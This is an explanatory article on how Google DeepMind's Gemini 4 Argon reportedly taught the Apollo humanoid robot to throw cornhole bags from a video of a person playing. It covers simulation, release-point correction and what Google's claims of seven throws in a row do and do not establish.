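# How Gemini 4 Argon corrected a robot's cornhole throws from video, and how much of the work was its own

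## What did Google show, and what did Rohan Thakur claim?

Gemini 4 Argon is a general-purpose AI model from Google DeepMind that takes in text, images and video and writes computer code. Google released it on 13 October 2026, and that month DeepMind showed it teaching Apollo, a humanoid robot built by the Texas company Apptronik, to play cornhole. In cornhole, players toss small bags at a sloped board with a hole in it. Argon started from a video of a person playing, and Google says Apollo ended with seven successful throws in a row.

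Google DeepMind and Apptronik already worked together. In July, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* that Apptronik had opened a site in Austin to collect real-world data for training humanoids with Google DeepMind. Apptronik introduced the current version of its robot, Apollo 2, at the same time, and some reports of the cornhole demonstration identify the robot as Apollo 2. Google's engineers therefore had reason to know the robot well.

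### The accounts, in order

Google DeepMind's own announcement came first. Antipov (2026), in *Робот посмотрел одно видео и научился новому трюку*, a Russian trade-press report of 19 October, linked to *Gemini*, Google DeepMind's web page for the model family, as the place where the demonstration appeared. According to Antipov, Argon received a recording of a person throwing, located the objects, calculated the movements the robot would need and then wrote code for a physics simulation in which the robot could practise. Antipov attributed the seven successes to the developers and added that nobody outside Google had confirmed the results. His account of the cornhole work ends with the simulation and does not describe a real throw going wrong and the next one changing.

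That step comes from Norman Di Palo, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In his own post, he called the result "zero-shot", a term that usually means doing a task without examples of it, but he also said the robot needed a few real throws. Whether these statements conflict depends on what "zero-shot" means here.

A description in four steps reached the press a week after Antipov's article. As 何 (2026), in *AI 模型 Gemini 4 Argon 觀看影片學習 助機器人精準投擲*, a Taiwanese news report, gave it, Argon watched the video and tracked the movement; measured positions in three dimensions and built the simulation; practised there and adjusted the robot's posture; and finally adjusted the release point on the real robot. The release point is the place in the arm's swing at which the hand lets go of the bag. On the real robot, according to 何, Argon observed the result of each throw and shifted that point by a few centimetres,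 until Apollo 2 put seven bags in a row into the hole. (Antipov wrote only of seven successful throws, which is slightly weaker, since in ordinary cornhole a bag that stays on the board also scores.)

Thakur presented the four steps as Argon's own statement about how it had learned. Most likely Google had published the description in the first person, with the model as narrator. If so, it is Google's account in a playful form and deserves as much trust as a company's account of its own product. If Argon generated the text, it deserves less trust, because a language model can produce a fluent description of a process whether or not the description is accurate.

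The Taiwanese report also said that a complex skill takes hours, compared with weeks of building simulations by hand. Antipov had pointed out a week earlier that Google had released no comparison of cost or speed with conventional methods, so these times are best read as Google's estimate.

Rohan Thakur, an engineer at Google DeepMind, made the most ambitious claim. He said that the model reasoned from video about what had gone wrong in each throw, reduced its error by doing so, and thereby learned from its own experience. In the four steps, the robot's release point moved until the bags went in, and Thakur's account adds that the model had a reason for each move.

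Google published a proper written report on Argon in the same week, but it was about Minecraft. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four copies of the model playing the survival video game with the single goal of killing its final monster, the Ender Dragon. It names the software library the agents used to control their players, and reports that they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times in a run of 27 hours and 14 minutes. Researchers could watch, pause or stop the run, and had no cause to intervene. These details let a reader judge how difficult the success was. For the cornhole throws, as Antipov noted, Google had not given the full record of attempts before the seven.

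### How a general model can move a robot

Robots are usually controlled by a policy, which is a rule or a neural network that turns what the robot senses into movements many times a second. A policy can be small and handle one task on one machine, or it can be very large. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traced the large kind to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model that also took in images and had been trained to produce robot actions directly. Researchers call these systems vision-language-action models. They turn camera images and an instruction in words into motion.

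Google DeepMind still builds models for robots, separate from its general models. In July 2026 it presented an action model that can control a full humanoid "from feet to fingertips" (Google DeepMind, 2026). It also presented Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model that interprets the scene, talks with people and plans tasks that take several minutes. Another action model followed four weeks after Argon's release, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) called it the company's most capable so far.

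Argon belongs to neither of these product lines. It is the same model that customers use for programming and office work, and Google did not sell it as a robot controller, which is why the cornhole demonstration was newsworthy. Argon outputs text and code, so it can't drive a shoulder motor directly and needs something to connect it to the robot.

Engineers use the word "harness" for the software, tools, instructions and limits that people put around a model so that it can operate a robot. Boston Dynamics' *tools for your to do list with spot and gemini robotics* describes one. The company wrote lightweight scripts that translated a Gemini Robotics model's choices into commands for Spot, its four-legged robot. It allowed five kinds of action: going to a location, taking a picture, identifying an object, grasping it and placing it somewhere else. Short instructions such as "take a picture"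 did not produce the behaviour the company's engineers expected, so they had to add more context to each tool's description.

Such actions are motion primitives, ready-made movement commands that a model can call without controlling each motor. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026), Google's post for developers on the day of Argon's release, describes a longer set. In that post, the model has to use a simple robotic arm to stand a fallen mug upright and put a crumpled napkin inside it. The prompt lists commands for looking at a spot, grasping at given coordinates and a given angle, moving by a small amount, and moving until the hand touches something. The harness also draws a grid over the wrist camera picture that the model sees, with lines two centimetres apart and coordinates in yellow, and a crosshair marks the point where the fingers would close.

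With that help, Argon's part in the mug task is to look at an annotated picture, decide what should happen next and fill in the numbers in a command. That is an accomplishment, but much less than controlling an arm from scratch. It is harder to tell how the work was divided in the cornhole case, because neither Antipov nor 何 names the software that turned Argon's choices into the swing of Apollo's arm.

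A simulation is a computer model of the robot, the bag and the board in which failed throws do no harm. Rao describes the same technique with Spot, which had to drop drink cans into a bin with a foot pedal. Argon built a model of the bin in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, and practised there before the real robot stepped on the pedal. This included keeping Spot balanced on three legs while the fourth pressed down.

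Simulations can also produce training data in bulk, and Google released figures for one such case. Antipov reported that Argon used a single photograph of a desk to build a simulated workspace for robot arms, then drew up 77 tasks and generated more than 4,500 practice episodes. With that data, the real robot's success rate in Google's internal tests rose from 56% to 75%, and the average time per task fell from 35 seconds to 24. A similar before-and-after measurement would be useful for cornhole.

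The last part is the correction loop, the cycle of throwing, observing the result, choosing a change and throwing again. The mug task also has a loop, but corrections can happen during an attempt, because an arm moving slowly over a table can stop halfway. Under the prompt in Rao's post, the model is to check a fresh camera image after every turn, look again if a grasp has failed, and choose at the start how finely to work, from two to four calls for a coarse attempt up to eight to twenty for a careful one.

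Once the robot's hand has opened, the model can't change where the bag lands, so it can only make corrections between throws, and a person or machine has to fetch the bag each time. In one respect this makes the job easier for a large general model. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) wrote that robots in everyday settings need to think quickly as well as accurately and to time their decisions to the pace of the physical world. Cornhole mostly removes that demand, because the swing can run as a fixed movement and the model can take as long as it needs to study a miss before the next attempt.

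### What "zero-shot" can mean beside a few real throws

In machine learning, a "shot" is a worked example. A model performs a task zero-shot if it gets no examples of that task, and one-shot if it gets one. By the strictest reading, the cornhole result isn't zero-shot, because the video of a person playing is an example. One could call it one-shot imitation.

Di Palo probably used "zero-shot" to mean that no one had collected cornhole data from the robot or trained a model for cornhole, and that the system used only a general model with a video and a harness. Robot learning normally depends on demonstrations in which a person steers the robot through the task, often hundreds of times, and on training a policy with the recordings. A system could make a few real throws and still be zero-shot in this sense.

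Roboticists have another use for the word. They say that a skill transfers zero-shot from simulation when it works on the hardware at the first attempt, with no further adjustment. If Apollo needed real throws to get its release point right, the skill did not transfer zero-shot in this sense. (The real throws could in principle have served to correct the simulation's physical values instead, a procedure called system identification, but the four-step description has the release point changing on the robot.)

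Google's usage supports the looser meaning. Rao lists the mug and napkin tasks under "zero-shot control", although the model works on them over several turns and has instructions for recovering from a failed grasp. Used this way, "zero-shot" describes what happened before the task began and doesn't indicate how many tries the task took. Di Palo's post is consistent if the term is read this way, although the term could mislead readers into thinking that the robot watched a video and then threw perfectly.

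### Four claims in one

Thakur's statement runs together several things that could be true or false separately.

1. **The error shrank.** The error of a throw is the distance and direction from the hole to the place where the bag came down. To show that it shrank, one needs the landing places of successive throws, in order. A run of hits at the end fits a shrinking error, and it also fits a throw that was nearly right from the beginning.
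2. **Video supplied the information.** There are two kinds of video in this story, the recording of the person and the pictures of Apollo's own throws, and Thakur's claim rests on the second. The alternatives are sensors in the robot's joints, or a person who types in that the bag fell ten centimetres short. 何 reported that cameras in the robot's head measured the position of the board and that Argon observed each result, without saying which camera recorded the bag.
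3. **The model reasoned about causes.** This requires a diagnosis: the bag fell short because the hand opened too early, for instance, and not because the arm swung too slowly. Moving the release point whenever a bag falls short requires no diagnosis at all.
4. **The system learned from its own experience.** At the least, later throws must have been better because of what happened in earlier ones. Whether anything outlasted the session is a further matter. A model can improve by using what is in front of it in its current session, which researchers call in-context learning, while its trained weights stay exactly as they were.

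Some parts of the claim could be true without the others. If an engineer had watched every throw and typed in the miss, the error might still have shrunk and Argon might still have reasoned well about the cause, but its information about the misses would not have come from video. If a ten-line program had measured each miss from the camera image and adjusted the release point in proportion, it would have reduced the error using only video. The system would then have learned from experience in a limited sense, without any reasoning.

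Google's four-step description supports the second part of Thakur's claim fairly directly. It supports the first by implication, since there would be little point in moving the release point if the throws did not improve. It fits the fourth if "learned" is read modestly. Thakur went beyond the description in the third part, because the description has no step between observing a result and shifting the release point by a few centimetres in which the model works out why the bag missed.

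## How did a video of a person become the robot's first throw?

Shifting the release point was the last stage of a longer process called "Video-to-Sim-to-Real". Each stage uses the output of earlier ones, so a mistake in tracking, for example, can affect the real throw.

| Stage | Input | Output | Error it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Video of a person throwing | Path and timing of the person's arm | Wrong depth, speed or moment of release |
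| Motion mapping | The person's arm path | Joint angles for Apollo over time | A swing that Apollo can't follow exactly |
| Measuring the board | Pictures from the head cameras | The board's position in three dimensions | The same aiming error in every throw |
| Writing the simulation | Robot's body, board's position | A program that predicts what a swing will do | Missing or simplified physics |
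| System identification | Recordings of the real robot moving | Better physical values for the simulation | Values that fit slow movements but not a fast throw |
| Practice | A trial swing | A swing that works in the simulation | Success that depends on the simulation's mistakes |

Google reported all of these stages except system identification. It may have skipped that stage, done it long before the demonstration, or counted it as part of building the simulation.

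### From the person's arm to Apollo's

Tracking means finding the person's shoulder, elbow, wrist and hand in each video frame and estimating their positions in three dimensions. Depth is hard to judge from a single camera because a short arm close to the lens can look the same size as a longer arm further away. Timing is also imprecise because at 30 frames a second, a common rate for video, a hand moving at six metres a second travels 20 centimetres between frames. The recording can show that the person threw underarm, how far back the arm went and roughly when the hand opened, but it is a poor source for a release point that must be accurate to within centimetres.

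Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a benchmark of spatial and physical reasoning, according to Rao. But measuring a fast swing is a different task from answering benchmark questions, and Antipov cautioned that a high score does not prove that a robot will manage unfamiliar actions outside a prepared setting.

Argon then mapped the person's movements onto Apollo's joints and hand, a step that roboticists call retargeting. If Apollo's forearm is longer than the person's, the same angles at the shoulder and elbow carry the hand along a different path and at a different speed. The robot therefore usually can't match both the person's joint angles and the path of their hand. It may also be unable to make some of the movements, because a joint stops earlier than a human one or a motor can't turn fast enough. Antipov wrote that the robot did not have to copy the person mechanically, and that the system had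 to choose movements to suit the robot's joints and motors.

Mistakes in describing a robot's joints can badly disrupt how it moves. Menlo's *Deep Dive*, a robot maker's notes on getting legs to walk, advises getting the joint mapping right before tuning anything else. The motors in those legs move the ankle through a linkage instead of directly, and errors in the mapping made the robot's behaviour unstable or seemingly random.

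The hand is probably the hardest part to map. In July, The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described an Apollo hand with five fingers and 22 joints that could tie knots and seal a ziplock bag, though neither 何 nor Antipov identified the hand that Apollo used for cornhole. A person lets go of a bag without thinking about each finger, but the software for a five-fingered hand like that has to specify which joints open, how far and in what order. A finger that opens late can drag on the cloth and turn the bag.

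The copy doesn't have to be faithful, because the bag's flight depends only on where it leaves the hand, how fast, in what direction and with how much spin. *Learning to Throw* (2026), a study of a drone that swings and releases a hanging load, supports this. When the researchers put the load's measured state at release into the equations of free flight, the calculated landing points matched the real ones to within millimetres. So the video mostly gave Apollo a sensible first guess at the swing.

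### Putting the board and the robot into software

The video of the person could not show where Apollo's own board stood, so Argon measured its position with the cameras in the robot's head. Errors at this stage come largely from camera calibration, the values used to convert a point in the picture into a direction in the room and to locate the camera relative to the arm. If the camera points one degree away from its calibrated direction, a board four metres away appears about seven centimetres from its true place, which is nearly half the width of a standard cornhole hole.

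The next step was simulation. A physics simulator divides time into short steps, often a few thousandths of a second each. At each step it adds up the forces on every part, such as gravity, motor torque and contact, then updates the part's speed and position. Someone has to supply the shapes and the physical values. 何 listed two things in Argon's simulated scene, the robot's body and the board. 何 described the practice as adjusting Apollo's posture and swing so that the arm moved through a smooth arc.

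The description of the practice does not mention a simulated bag. If there was none, the practice could still show that Apollo could make the swing without jerking or hitting itself, and a formula could have predicted where the bag would land. If there was one, Argon had to decide how to represent a cloth sack of loose filling, and the easiest choice is a rigid block.

Even a well-written simulation starts with guesses about friction, weight and motors. System identification replaces those guesses with values fitted to the real robot. An engineer sends the robot a command and records its joint angles over time, q_real(t). The engineer then runs the same command in the simulation with a set of physical values p, which gives q_sim(t, p), and looks for the p that minimizes the total squared difference, Σ [q_real(t) − q_sim(t, p)]². For its robot's legs, Menlo had to account for the inertia that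 each motor's spinning rotor adds to the joint through the gears, and for how much torque a motor can still deliver at a given speed. Both would matter in a throw, because the arm has to gain speed quickly.

Adjusting a simulator's values doesn't help if the simulator leaves out an effect. CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility* describes a team working on a humanoid that jumps and kicks, which explored system identification but ended up using another method. The team replayed recordings of the real robot in simulation, found where the simulation diverged from the recordings and trained a model to correct the difference.

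It is not known whether anyone fitted Argon's simulation to Apollo in either way. Rao wrote that Argon can reconstruct "physically calibrated" simulations from a robot's camera feeds, first-person video or even sketches on paper. But a sketch contains no information about friction or motor delay, so those values have to come from the model's general knowledge, the robot's maker or tests on the machine.

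Once the simulation was running, Argon could easily try a swing, look at the result, change something and try again. But a swing might succeed only because of an error in the simulation. *Learning to Throw* trained policies in two different simulators, PhysX and Newton, and ran each policy in both for 8,192 throws to test how much the results depended on the choice of simulator. Another common precaution is to vary friction, weight and delay at random during practice and keep only what works across the whole range. Neither 何 nor Antipov reported that Argon did this.

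### Why a throw that works in simulation misses

*Learning to Throw Objects Safely in Multi-Obstacle Environments* (2026) gives an idea of the gap between simulation and reality for other robots. The researchers trained throwing policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot without further adjustment. In one setting, two versions succeeded 12 and 14 times out of 20 throws each, slightly worse than in simulation. One recurring cause of failure was a late release. The command to open the gripper reached it through the robot's controller, with a delay that depended on the network and on what the robot was doing at the time.

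The fingers still need time to move after the command arrives. In *Data efficient Robotic Object Throwing with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the researchers estimated this delay by throwing a rubber ball at three speeds, from 1.2 to 2.8 metres a second. They sent the opening command up to 0.3 seconds early and compared the distances thrown with those given by the ballistic equations. They settled on 0.24 seconds but thought some delay probably remained. A gripper may also still be holding the object after it starts to open, so *FlipItRight* (2026) measures both when the gripper starts to open and when the object comes free, and uses the average as the effective release time.

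A little arithmetic shows why a delay matters in cornhole. Without air resistance, a bag that lands at the height at which it left the hand travels a distance

R = v² sin(2θ) / g,

where v is its speed at release, θ its angle above the horizontal and g the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose that an arm 70 centimetres long swings underarm and releases the bag at 30 degrees for a throw of four metres. The hand is then moving at about 6.7 metres a second. If the fingers let go ten milliseconds late, the hand has moved almost seven centimetres further along its arc and the bag leaves about 5.5 degrees more steeply. It lands nearly half a metre too far.

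If the planned release is at 45 degrees, the same delay moves the landing place by only a couple of centimetres, because a steeper angle no longer adds distance. How far a slow finger could move the landing place therefore depended heavily on the swing Argon chose in simulation. Argon later shifted the release point by a few centimetres, which at these speeds would correspond to a timing error of less than a hundredth of a second, a small fraction of the delay measured with the rubber ball.

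Motor lag tends to make throws fall short, because an arm near its top speed can lag behind the commanded movement, so the bag leaves too slowly. Distance grows with the square of speed, so a throw that is 2% too slow lands about 4% short, or 16 centimetres over four metres. *Learning to Throw*, a drone study, found that loads fell short because they were too slow at release, which also explained why the shortfall grew with the distance to the target.

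The bag itself also makes the throw harder. A standard one is about 15 centimetres square and weighs roughly 450 grams. Air drag would shorten a four-metre throw by about five centimetres if the bag flew edge-on, and by several times that if it flew with its flat side to the air. The filling also shifts in the hand, which changes the bag's shape and its grip on the fingers.

Some of these errors remain even after careful measurement. In *Fast Planning for Multi-object Multi-target Throwing* (2026), the researchers used a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand. They measured the release delay with a force sensor and sent the opening command early to compensate. They attributed the remaining misses mainly to objects sliding and pivoting in the hand, which their model ignored, and to a lesser extent to variation in release timing and the arm's errors near its speed limit.

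Any errors of this kind that remained after simulation had to be corrected using Apollo's real throws. A constant delay or a badly calibrated camera shifts every throw in the same direction, so one well-chosen change can offset it. But if the bag slips differently each time, no fixed release point will solve the problem.

### The desk and the pedal bin

The measured gain from simulated practice that Antipov reported was for robot arms working at a desk, not for cornhole. Their success rate rose from 56% to 75% after roughly 60 simulated episodes for each of the 77 tasks.

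Antipov didn't say how many real attempts there were. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size with 20 attempts before and 20 after, but would be unlikely to with 100 of each. The desk test also used simulation differently. Its episodes presumably trained a policy to cope with many situations, whereas in cornhole Argon needed one good swing. So we can't use the 19-point gain to estimate how much closer to the hole Apollo's first throw landed because of the practice.

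Spot's work with the pedal bin is the best-documented parallel, since Google published both a video and the prompt. Spot has 12 joints in its legs and six in its arm. According to Rao, Spot picked up a can, and Argon checked the view from the wrist camera, then practised the three-legged stance in simulation. Spot then stepped on the real pedal, Argon checked that the hand was centred over the open bin, and Spot dropped the can.

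Balancing on three legs is well suited to simulation. A robot standing still stays up as long as its centre of mass is above the triangle formed by its three feet, which depends mostly on weights and lengths that the manufacturer knows. The pedal's stiffness is harder to get right because a camera can't measure it, but a foot that lands two centimetres off centre or presses harder than necessary will probably still open the lid.

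Spot's task also allowed for checks between the practice and the real action. Google's prompt required Argon to use the front cameras to confirm that the foot was lined up with the pedal before Spot stepped down. A similar look at the board before each swing could have caught an error in Apollo's aim, but not a finger that opens ten milliseconds late.

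## How can watching a miss tell the robot what to change?

Nobody can predict that a finger will open late, but the error affects where the bag lands, so the correction loop starts there. A camera films the throw, and the model, or a program working for it, measures how far and in which direction the bag missed the hole, such as 40 centimetres short and five to the left. Turning that miss into a change in some setting takes a guess at the cause, or at least a rule about which setting moves the bag which way. The robot then throws again, and the next landing shows whether the change helped.

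The source reports shifts of a few centimetres in Apollo's release point but gives no throwing distance, speed or size of miss, so the throws in the worked examples below are invented.

### From a miss to a new setting

By the range formula, a four-metre throw on level ground, released at 45 degrees, needs a release speed of about 6.26 metres a second. A 1% error in that speed changes the distance by 2%, or eight centimetres, which is roughly the radius of the 15-centimetre-wide hole. For the first throw to go in reliably, a simulation would have to predict the hand's speed to better than 1% and get everything else right.

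Correcting a miss takes much less knowledge. Call the miss e, the distance by which the bag lands beyond the hole (negative if it falls short). Suppose that raising a setting by one unit really moves the landing place by s centimetres, while the model behind the correction assumes ŝ. To cancel the miss, the model changes the setting by −e/ŝ. The bag's landing place actually moves by s times that amount, so the next miss is

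e_next = e − (s/ŝ)e = (1 − s/ŝ)e.

If ŝ, the assumed effect of the setting, is exactly right, one correction removes the whole miss. If the true effect is only 70% of ŝ, each correction leaves 30% of the miss, so a miss of 40 centimetres shrinks to 12 and then 3.6. The bag goes into the hole after two corrections, even though ŝ overestimates the effect by more than 40%.

The miss shrinks whenever s/ŝ is between 0 and 2. If the ratio is above 1, the bag lands alternately long and short. With a ratio of 1.5, for example, a throw 40 centimetres short leads to one 20 centimetres long and then one 10 centimetres short. Above 2, the misses still alternate but grow. Below 0, the model has the direction wrong, and each correction makes the miss bigger. Correction can therefore still work with a poor estimate of how strongly a setting affects the throw, but only if the direction of the effect is right.

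If the bag fell short, letting go later helps on a flat throw but makes a high lob land even shorter. For a four-metre throw with the same 70-centimetre arm as before, letting go one centimetre further along the arc adds about eight centimetres of distance at a launch angle of 30 degrees and little more than one at 45. At 55 degrees it takes away about three, because the bag goes higher at the expense of distance.

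This also gives some idea of what Apollo's corrections could have done. With a release at about 30 degrees, shifts of two to four centimetres would have removed misses of roughly 15 to 30 centimetres. Near 45 degrees they would have done very little. (Google may instead have meant that the whole swing moved forward in space, in which case the bag would simply land a few centimetres further on.)

The closest published example of such a loop is a juggling robot. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid On-Robot Learning for Dynamic Manipulation Skills*, used a two-armed robot with three-fingered hands to juggle three small beanbags. Their crude starting model assumed that a beanbag lands wherever the robot aims it. With that model alone, the robot couldn't complete a single cycle of any juggling pattern. But the model also implies that moving the aim by ten centimetres moves the landing place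 by ten centimetres (ŝ = 1 in the notation above), and this was close enough to learn from.

The robot ran five trials of the basic three-ball pattern, each starting with an empty memory. In every trial it had learned the pattern by the eighth attempt, each attempt containing many throws, after an average of 53 seconds of juggling. As the memory filled, the program used similar past throws to re-estimate how far the landing place moved when the aim changed, so its estimate got closer to the true value. The program is a numerical rule and contains no language model.

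Lee and colleagues also reduced the size of each correction, because a full correction based on an imperfect local estimate can be far too large. In the simplest case, with one remembered throw and the one-for-one assumption, their formula changes the aim by about 77% of the miss.

Their robot updated its aim during the juggling, which Apollo didn't need to do. A five-ball juggler by Ploeger and Peters, which Lee and colleagues describe as closely related, is more like cornhole because it ran a fixed sequence of throws without watching the balls and changed the sequence only between attempts. It needed one or two attempts. However, it threw from cups, which release a ball far more predictably than fingers do.

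### One miss, several causes

If the board never moves, the loop can correct a miss without identifying its cause. A slow arm and a wrong measurement of the board's distance can both leave the bag eight centimetres short, and aiming eight centimetres further corrects the miss in either case. The cause matters when someone moves the board from four metres to six, because the two errors may then need different corrections.

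| What was wrong | Correction made at 4 m | Where the bag lands at 6 m |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1% too slow | Aim 8 cm further | 4 cm short |
| Arm 1% too slow | Raise the speed by 1% | On target |
| Board's distance read 8 cm too short | Aim 8 cm further | On target |
| Board's distance read 8 cm too short | Raise the speed by 1% | 4 cm too far |

All four corrections work at four metres. In the first row, the slow arm shortens the throw by 2%, or 12 centimetres at six metres, and the old correction makes up only eight. The bag lands four centimetres short, which is still within the hole's radius but uses up half the margin. If the arm had been moving 3% too slowly, a correction chosen the same way would leave the bag about 12 centimetres short, and it would miss.

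Moving the board would therefore be an easy way to test whether Argon had found the cause of the misses or just a setting that worked. Antipov wrote that Google had not shown how well the skills work when conditions change.

In principle, the video could have revealed the cause of a miss, because different faults change the flight in different ways. The four-metre throw released at 30 degrees, for example, should rise about 58 centimetres above the hand. If it lands eight centimetres short because the arm was 1% slow, the top of the arc will be about one centimetre too low. If the hand opened one centimetre too early, the top will be about three centimetres too low. If the camera misread the board's distance, the flight will be exactly as planned, but the board will not be where the robot expected it. Telling these faults apart from a single throw requires measuring the arc to within about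 a centimetre, which is harder than measuring the miss from where the bag lies on the board.

Varying one thing at a time is a more dependable way to find a cause. *Data efficient Robotic Object Throwing with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* did this with a rubber ball, testing each speed with each opening delay to separate the effects of the two. The researchers then used the same delay for every object in their baseline method. That is right only to the extent that the delay comes from the gripper rather than from how the ball leaves the fingers.

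Engineers can also build a known cause of misses into the simulation, so that the loop doesn't have to correct for it. For a humanoid called Chuck, *Whole-Body Dynamic Throwing with Legged Manipulators* (2024) added 100 milliseconds to the simulated release, because the real hand took about that long to open. Chuck's motors received commands 50 times a second, which could also limit how finely it can correct a throw. If the command to open the hand is sent at the same rate, the release can move only in steps of 20 milliseconds, or about 13 centimetres of arc at the speeds in these examples. To shift a release by two or three centimetres, Apollo would have needed more frequent commands or a change to the swing itself.

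### Steady error and scatter

The explanation so far assumes that throws repeat exactly, but real throws scatter. With the same settings, the bag lands in a slightly different place each time. A correction can remove the steady part of the error, which is the average miss over many throws. It can't remove the scatter, because the random error in one throw contains no information about the next.

Correcting random scatter as if it were steady error makes the throws less accurate. Suppose the steady error is gone and throw n misses by a random amount εₙ with variance σ². A full correction shifts the aim by −εₙ, so the next miss is εₙ₊₁ − εₙ. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the miss has variance 2σ². The variance stays at 2σ² if the robot keeps correcting after every throw. If the scatter were normally distributed with a standard deviation of five centimetres, about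 87% of throws would land within 7.5 centimetres of the right distance when the robot left its settings alone, but only about 71% would with a full correction after every throw.

The usual remedy is to correct only part of each miss. If the loop corrects a fraction k and its model of the setting is accurate, each correction leaves 1 − k of any steady error, and the variance settles at 2σ²/(2 − k). With k = ½, the steady error halves at each throw, and the variance ends up a third higher than without corrections, compared with twice as high under full correction. It's better still to correct the first miss fully, the second by half, the third by a third and so on. The total correction then equals the average of all the misses, adjusted for the aim at the time, and the extra variance after n throws is only σ²/n.

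Lee and colleagues measured a similar trade-off by changing how closely their program stayed to its starting model. The robot learned slowly when the program stayed too close to that model, and its learning varied more from one trial to the next when the program followed recent throws too closely.

The hole in cornhole gives some protection against needless corrections. When a bag goes in, the final picture shows no miss, so a loop that uses only that picture leaves the settings unchanged. It isn't known whether Argon changed anything between the seven successful throws.

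Argon reportedly adjusted the release point, but when a small change in that setting moves the landing place a long way, so does a small timing error. In the example with the release at 30 degrees, the hand covers one centimetre of arc in about 1.5 milliseconds, and that centimetre moves the landing place by eight centimetres. A random variation of 1.5 milliseconds in the fingers would therefore be enough to put the middle of the bag on the rim. Seven hits in a row with a flat throw would need a very repeatable hand, a shorter distance than four metres, or luck. At two metres, the same timing error would move the landing place less than half as far.

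Some scatter is the steady effect of something nobody measured. If a bag flies short whenever it lies crooked in the hand, the misses look random until the system checks how the bag is lying, and then it could allow for them. *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot, which later learned to juggle, playing catch with a second robot. It had to pass the baseball from its catching hand to its throwing hand before each throw, and many of the failures began when the ball ended up misaligned. The juggling program partly allowed for this by using both where the robot had meant to catch the previous ball and where that ball had actually arrived, because the difference indicates how the ball is lying in the hand. For Apollo, it would be simpler to put the bag into the hand the same way every time.

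Sometimes the scatter has no such pattern. *Fast Planning for Multi-object Multi-target Throwing* lists refining throws from past experience as one way to improve accuracy, and making the throw less sensitive to an uncertain release as another. The second is the one that helps when the object slides differently each time.

The steady error can also change. Lee and colleagues found that a behaviour could work well one day and fail consistently on another, although nobody had deliberately altered the robot or the balls. Cleaning the hands and the balls once forced the robot to relearn its throws. They suspected that dust and humidity also had an effect, but did not test this systematically. With a cloth bag in a rubbery hand, a release point that worked in the morning might need another correction in the afternoon.

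### What the camera misses

The landing is the easiest part of a throw to film. The bag lies still and the board's position is already known, so the bag's direction from the camera is enough to locate it. If the camera is four metres away and 1.4 metres above a level board, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels (plausible for high-definition video), a one-pixel error shifts the bag's estimated position by a little over a centimetre.

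Without the board as a reference, depth is much harder to judge. A 15-centimetre bag four metres away is about 38 pixels wide in the same camera's image. If the model judges distance from the bag's apparent size, an error of one pixel puts the bag about 11 centimetres too near or too far. A camera in the robot's head looks along the line of flight, so this error affects how long or short the throw appears. A second camera at the side would largely solve the problem.

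A bag may not stop where it landed, because it can slide up the board. This does little harm if the slide is about the same each time. A bag that clips the front edge and drops to the floor is a bigger problem, because then a tiny change in the throw produces a large change in the result, and the rate s is no longer constant. Lee and colleagues saw something similar at release. In their hardest pattern, a ball often touched the fingers again as it left the hand, which could abruptly change the throw. The robot learned that throw more slowly and less consistently than the matching one with its other hand.

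Video helps least at the release. At 30 frames a second, the hand usually opens between two frames. With an exposure of a hundredth of a second, the bag also travels about six centimetres while each frame is being captured, which blurs it. Software can recover some of the missing detail by fitting a curve to the whole flight, which lasts between 20 and 27 frames in these examples, and calculating backwards to the hand. Morgan and colleagues avoided most of the difficulty by using a motion-capture system, which recorded the ball's position 240 times a second. At that rate, a cornhole bag would move less than three centimetres between measurements.

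Slow processing, by contrast, hardly matters for correcting the next throw. The juggling robot's cameras ran at 30 frames a second, and locating a ball took another tenth of a second. Some sideways throws ended too quickly for the robot to track the ball and adjust its catch, but it could still measure where the ball had landed and use that measurement for the next throw.

What Argon can learn from a video also depends on how it receives the video. In one of Rao's examples, Argon directs Gemini Omni, a Google model that generates video of what robot hands would do, to arrange five Scrabble tiles into the word "ARGON", which took 33 steps. Argon's prompt includes frames from the latest clip, with instructions to inspect them before it writes the next command. If the cornhole footage also arrived as selected frames, the choice of frames limited what Argon could find out about the release. Rao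 also lists "iterative self-improvement on hardware" among Argon's uses, which fairly describes the cornhole loop.

Video would not show how hard the fingers press, whatever the frame rate. A bag starts to slip when the grip weakens, which may happen before the fingers visibly move. *FlipItRight* used the gripper's own width reading and counted a release as starting when the fingers had opened by half a millimetre. To find the width at which an object comes free, the researchers had the gripper close on it as gently as possible until contact stopped the fingers. Lee and colleagues likewise expected touch sensors or joint readings to show how a ball sits in the hand more directly than vision does.

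Apollo's joint sensors could have supplied part of the information missing from the images. In Rao's task with the mug and napkin, the harness gave Argon the camera image and a text file with the hand's position and whether it was holding anything. If the cornhole harness also gave Argon the arm's speed during the swing, Argon could have told a slow arm from a mistimed release much more easily. But it would then have diagnosed the miss partly from joint sensors, and Thakur's claim was about video.

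## What do seven successful throws in a row establish?

Thakur claimed that the robot's error shrank from throw to throw. The few published numbers relevant to this claim are the seven successes in a row, a release point that moved by a few centimetres, and Norman Di Palo's remark that Apollo needed a few real throws. None of them gives the size of an early miss.

### What Google has left out

Six days after Argon's release, Antipov objected that there was no full record of attempts, no evidence of how well the skill works under changed conditions and no outside confirmation. 何 repeated the count of seven a week later, but this doesn't confirm the count, because both reports rely on Google's account.

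Neither report gives:

- the total number of throws
- the size of each miss, in order
- the distance from the robot to the board
- the number of sessions, or whether any of them failed
- results with the board moved or with a different bag

The throwing distance alone makes a large difference to how accurate the aim must be. Adults play with the boards 27 feet (about 8.2 metres) apart. At that range, aiming half a degree to one side puts the middle of the bag on the rim of the hole. At two metres, the robot can be off by about two degrees before the same thing happens.

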